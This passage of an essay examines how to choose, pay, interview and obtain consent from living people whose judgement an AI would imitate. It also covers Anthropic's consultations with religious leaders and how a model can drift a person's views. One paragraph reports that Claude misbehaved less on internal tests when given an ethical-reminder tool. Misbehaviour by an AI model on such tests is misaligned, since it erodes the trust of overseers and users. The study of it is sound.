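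The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues study wise reasoning, which includes admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a compromise. In their earlier work, people talked through a conflict and trained coders rated what they said. *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, by Brienza, Kung and colleagues including Grossmann, introduced a cheaper method, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, on which people report how they thought about a specific difficulty in their own lives instead of how they think in general. Among 4,463 participants, scores on the new scale did not seem to depend on self-deception or on wanting to make a good impression, whereas general self-descriptions did.

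But people's scores change considerably over time. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* cites a correlation of 0.48 between scores two years apart. At that correlation, people at the 98th percentile the first time would score at around the 84th on average the second time. Brienza and colleagues also found only modest consistency from one situation to another, and suggest that measuring someone once may not be enough. This fits Johnson and colleagues' view that most people are wise at some moments and foolish at others. A project would do better to test candidates on several cases of the kind its users will bring. It might then choose the judge for questions about medical secrets and someone else for family quarrels.

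### Scoring people against outcomes

Researchers can measure how good someone's judgement has been on questions whose answers they can check. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) used such questions to test whether professionals can tell who among them has the best judgement. At six workshops, 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health rated how well they and the others would do on factual questions about their subject. They then answered five to ten questions privately, discussed them, and answered again.

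The specialists largely agreed about who would do well, even at workshops where most of them had just met and had heard only a minute or so about each other's careers. Their ratings were a poor guide to who actually did well. After discussion, the correlation between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12. A negative figure means that the more respected people were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with so few people and questions at each workshop, only a strong one would have been. Five of the six were negative, so reputation may help somewhat in predicting accuracy.

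*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar test with 76 participants. Their age, title and how the researchers recruited them (including through another participant's recommendation) made no clear difference to their accuracy. Those who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better at judging how sure to be.

A few scored questions would therefore be a useful check on reputation, but the judge's main subject has few outcomes that anyone can score. The trainers could count how often higher courts overturned her rulings, but that would measure how far she agreed with other judges. They could instead test her on the facts her advice depends on, such as how many patients tell their relatives about a hereditary disease within a month of a doctor urging them to. Someone who is badly wrong about this may give poor advice about how long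 the doctor should wait, even if her principles are sound.

### One subject or several

No test settles whom to imitate, so the choice will depend partly on the choosers' own views. Leong thinks it is better for this subjectivity to be visible, and that naming individuals makes it hard to miss because humans are highly attuned to status.

He thinks a poor choice would do limited damage, for three reasons. The first subjects could help the project find people it had overlooked. Different wise people would often make similar recommendations, especially if the project used them only to help train a further AI. And if the imitations debated each other well, a badly chosen one would have little influence.

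The first reason looks weak given Burgman and colleagues' results, because people can agree about whom to respect without being right. If the judge recommended other subjects, she might well name lawyers who think as she does. The second depends on how much wise people agree, and the students' nominees differed considerably on justice and tradition. The third assumes that the better adviser usually wins a debate, which is uncertain because a persuasive speaker can make a bad principle sound convincing.

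There are still good reasons to imitate more than one person. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, the average of everyone's estimates after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the most respected person's first estimates. On yes-or-no questions, if three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes, so a project should look for subjects with different backgrounds and politics.

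Moral advice is harder to average, and Leong's main reason for copying whole people was to keep each person's outlook intact. A project could keep a separate model of each subject and show users where the models disagree. Leong expects such disagreements to make users less likely to trust any one imitation too much. Users would lose that benefit if they saw only the judge's answers or a blend of everyone's.

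Each extra subject takes another twenty hours of somebody's time, so three subjects are much more realistic than thirty. The project should publish the subjects' names, how it chose them and whom else it asked, because a list of volunteers leaves out the people who refused.

### What AI companies have asked religious thinkers

Some AI companies already consult living people about morality. In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to a private two-day meeting at its headquarters. They discussed questions such as how Claude should respond to users in emotional distress (Bryan, 2026, *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in*). Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a second meeting in late April with participants from several other traditions, including Judaism, Hinduism and Sikhism.

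*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by May the company had consulted clergy and academics from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic says it wants to learn how good character forms, without aligning its models with any one tradition. It hopes the conversations will inform Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviours it tests.

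The accounts from Anthropic, the participants and the press describe discussion and feedback. None of them shows the company imitating any of these people or mentions collecting a person's answers to train a model of them. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended in March, told Scientific American that participants weren't always clear about what should happen next.

The meetings have led to at least one experiment. Scholars of character formation had talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, though the company doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The experiment drew on the scholars' idea about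 how people become good and did not try to reproduce their judgements.

In October, Fauria (2026) reported objections to this kind of consultation in the Associated Press article *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*. Webb Keane, an anthropologist, said that companies risk treating religion as a rule book. That approach suits religions built around scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but can distort traditions whose followers don't see them chiefly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worried that AI mixes traditions together until it makes sense of none of them. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who attended one of Anthropic's meetings, was more favourable and praised the company's engagement with religion as rigorous.

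Carozza's objection resembles Leong's warning about combining Warren Buffett with the Dalai Lama. Imitating named people separately would answer much of Carozza's objection, because each model would keep one person's way of fitting ideas together. It would not answer Keane's objection, because if a rabbi's wisdom lies partly in ritual and in long relationships with a congregation, twenty hours of questions about imaginary cases will mostly collect the part that resembles a set of rules.

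Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to look at what companies do and the incentives their business creates than to ask whether executives are sincere. The same test would apply to a company that imitated the judge, because the company could sincerely want her wisdom and still prefer the answers that kept customers happy.

### Payment and the interviewer's influence

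Even a well-chosen subject may answer differently because a project is asking. Payment is one possible reason. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous.

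Both groups were paid, so the experiment shows how people are influenced by whom they think they are working for, not by money itself. The judge's position is still closely parallel. If she knows that a hospital company is funding the project, she may lean, without noticing, towards answers that protect hospitals.

The trainers can at least avoid rewarding particular answers. They could pay her a fixed hourly fee, agreed in advance, that doesn't depend on what she says or how well the model predicts her. A share of the income from the finished model would be riskier because it would reward her for giving advice that users like. The trainers could also compare her paid answers with her old rulings on similar cases. If the two differ, she may have changed her mind, but a consistent shift towards the funder's interests would be a warning sign.

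Telling the judge why the trainers chose her could also affect her answers. Glück and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people did worse on the Berlin tasks when researchers told them to give a wise response. The trainers should ask the judge what she would advise and keep the word "wisdom" out of their questions.

An AI interviewer may influence her more directly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it.

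Suggesting text is more intrusive than asking questions, but trainers do something similar when they give the judge machine-written reasoning to correct, so they should collect her own reasoning first. An interviewer's wording can also lead her, even without suggesting an answer. "Would you protect the patient's privacy?" and "Would you leave his sister at risk?" may be about the same case but invite different replies. For the cases that matter most, a person should check the wording in advance, and the interviewer should not reveal the model's prediction until she has answered.

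### When the subject learns from the model

Leong sees an advantage in living subjects because they can use wise AI to become wiser. He hopes that repeating this process could lead to a "wisdom explosion", in which people and AI systems keep making each other wiser until they surpass any human.

The same loop could carry the judge towards the model's mistakes. Suppose she rates telling the sister about a hereditary disease at 60 out of 100, and a bias in the base model makes the trained model always rate it five points lower than she does. After talking to the model, she moves a fifth of the way towards its view, to 59. The trainers collect her new answer and retrain the model, which now gives 54. If she moves one point in each round, after 20 rounds she is at 40, and has gone from mildly favouring disclosure to mildly opposing it.

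The usual accuracy test would not detect this, because the model is never more than five points from her current view. The gap shrinks to four each time she talks to the model, so its score would improve slightly as it changed her mind.

Glickman and Sharot demonstrated a loop of this kind in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024). People judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy overall, and they chose "sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias, choosing "sad" 65% of the time. New participants who interacted with the system became more likely to choose "sad" themselves. The judge may be harder to influence, because she has thought about confidentiality for far longer than the participants had thought about the faces, but she would also be talking to a model that argues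 in her own style.

The trainers can look for drift in several ways:

- Keep a dated copy of her answers from before she used any model of herself.
- Set aside some topics that she never discusses with the model, and ask about them again each year.
- Record the direction of the model's known errors, and check whether her views move the same way.
- Let her consult imitations of other people more often than her own.

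Suppose that after a year her views have changed much more on the topics she discussed with the model than on others. If they have moved towards errors the trainers had already recorded, the model is probably pulling her views that way. If they have moved in other directions and she can point to facts or arguments she hadn't considered, she may have learned something. Both may be happening, and the trainers would have trouble separating them with only one subject.

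### Consent and control

Companies and professionals already use imitations of living people. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes an imitation of Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency issuer Circle. He built it with Claude, using his podcast interviews, public writing and internal company messages. More than 1,000 employees can consult it before bringing something to him.

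Harvard Business School uses AI versions of its professors to advise students on start-up ideas in an online course. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer there, also tried offering his AI version for student meetings, but it didn't go well because the students wanted to meet him. People who consulted an imitation of the judge might likewise value her attention as much as her opinion.

Allaire runs the company that uses his double, so he can presumably change it or switch it off. Other subjects may have less control. The start-up Sensay plans to help companies make AI versions of departing employees that stay on as a sort of consultant. A former employee may be unable to find out what the double says, or to correct it when the company's circumstances change.

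Few people could closely supervise a popular imitation of themselves. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has one that holds about 100 conversations a day. If the judge's imitation were as busy and she reviewed ten conversations a week, she would see about one in 70. She should therefore decide in advance what it may be used for.

In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) sets out conditions for research on such imitations. The people being imitated should agree to what their data will be used for and for how long, and be able to withdraw their consent. Researchers should protect the interviews, eventually destroy them, and prevent anyone from using the imitation to impersonate the person outside the study. Brunet also describes a "delegate", a partial copy made for one task and a limited time, which reports to the original person at the end. For example, the judge might allow an imitation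 to advise hospital staff on confidentiality for two years, then ask for a summary of its advice before deciding whether to renew it.

If she changes her mind, withdrawing is only partly practical. The trainers can delete her own adapter in minutes, but her answers also helped to train the common adapter in the fifth step of Leong's recipe. The trainers would have to retrain that adapter without her answers, along with every personal adapter built on top of it. If the project has let others download her adapter, it can't recall the copies. The safest arrangement is to keep her adapter on the project's own servers and leave her answers out of the common one until she has seen how the imitation behaves.

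Destroying the interviews also conflicts with keeping the imitation up to date, since the trainers will need her answers whenever they replace the base model. She could let them keep the question-and-answer pairs and delete only the recordings. But she can't consent for everyone she talks about. Her stories may reveal details about former clients and litigants, so somebody should remove those details before training a model on the stories.

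The agreement should also cover what happens if she becomes ill or dies, because the imitation could go on answering in her name after she can no longer correct it or withdraw her consent. The trainers need to ask her beforehand what she would want. She might want it to stop at once, or to continue with a clear notice of when she last reviewed it.
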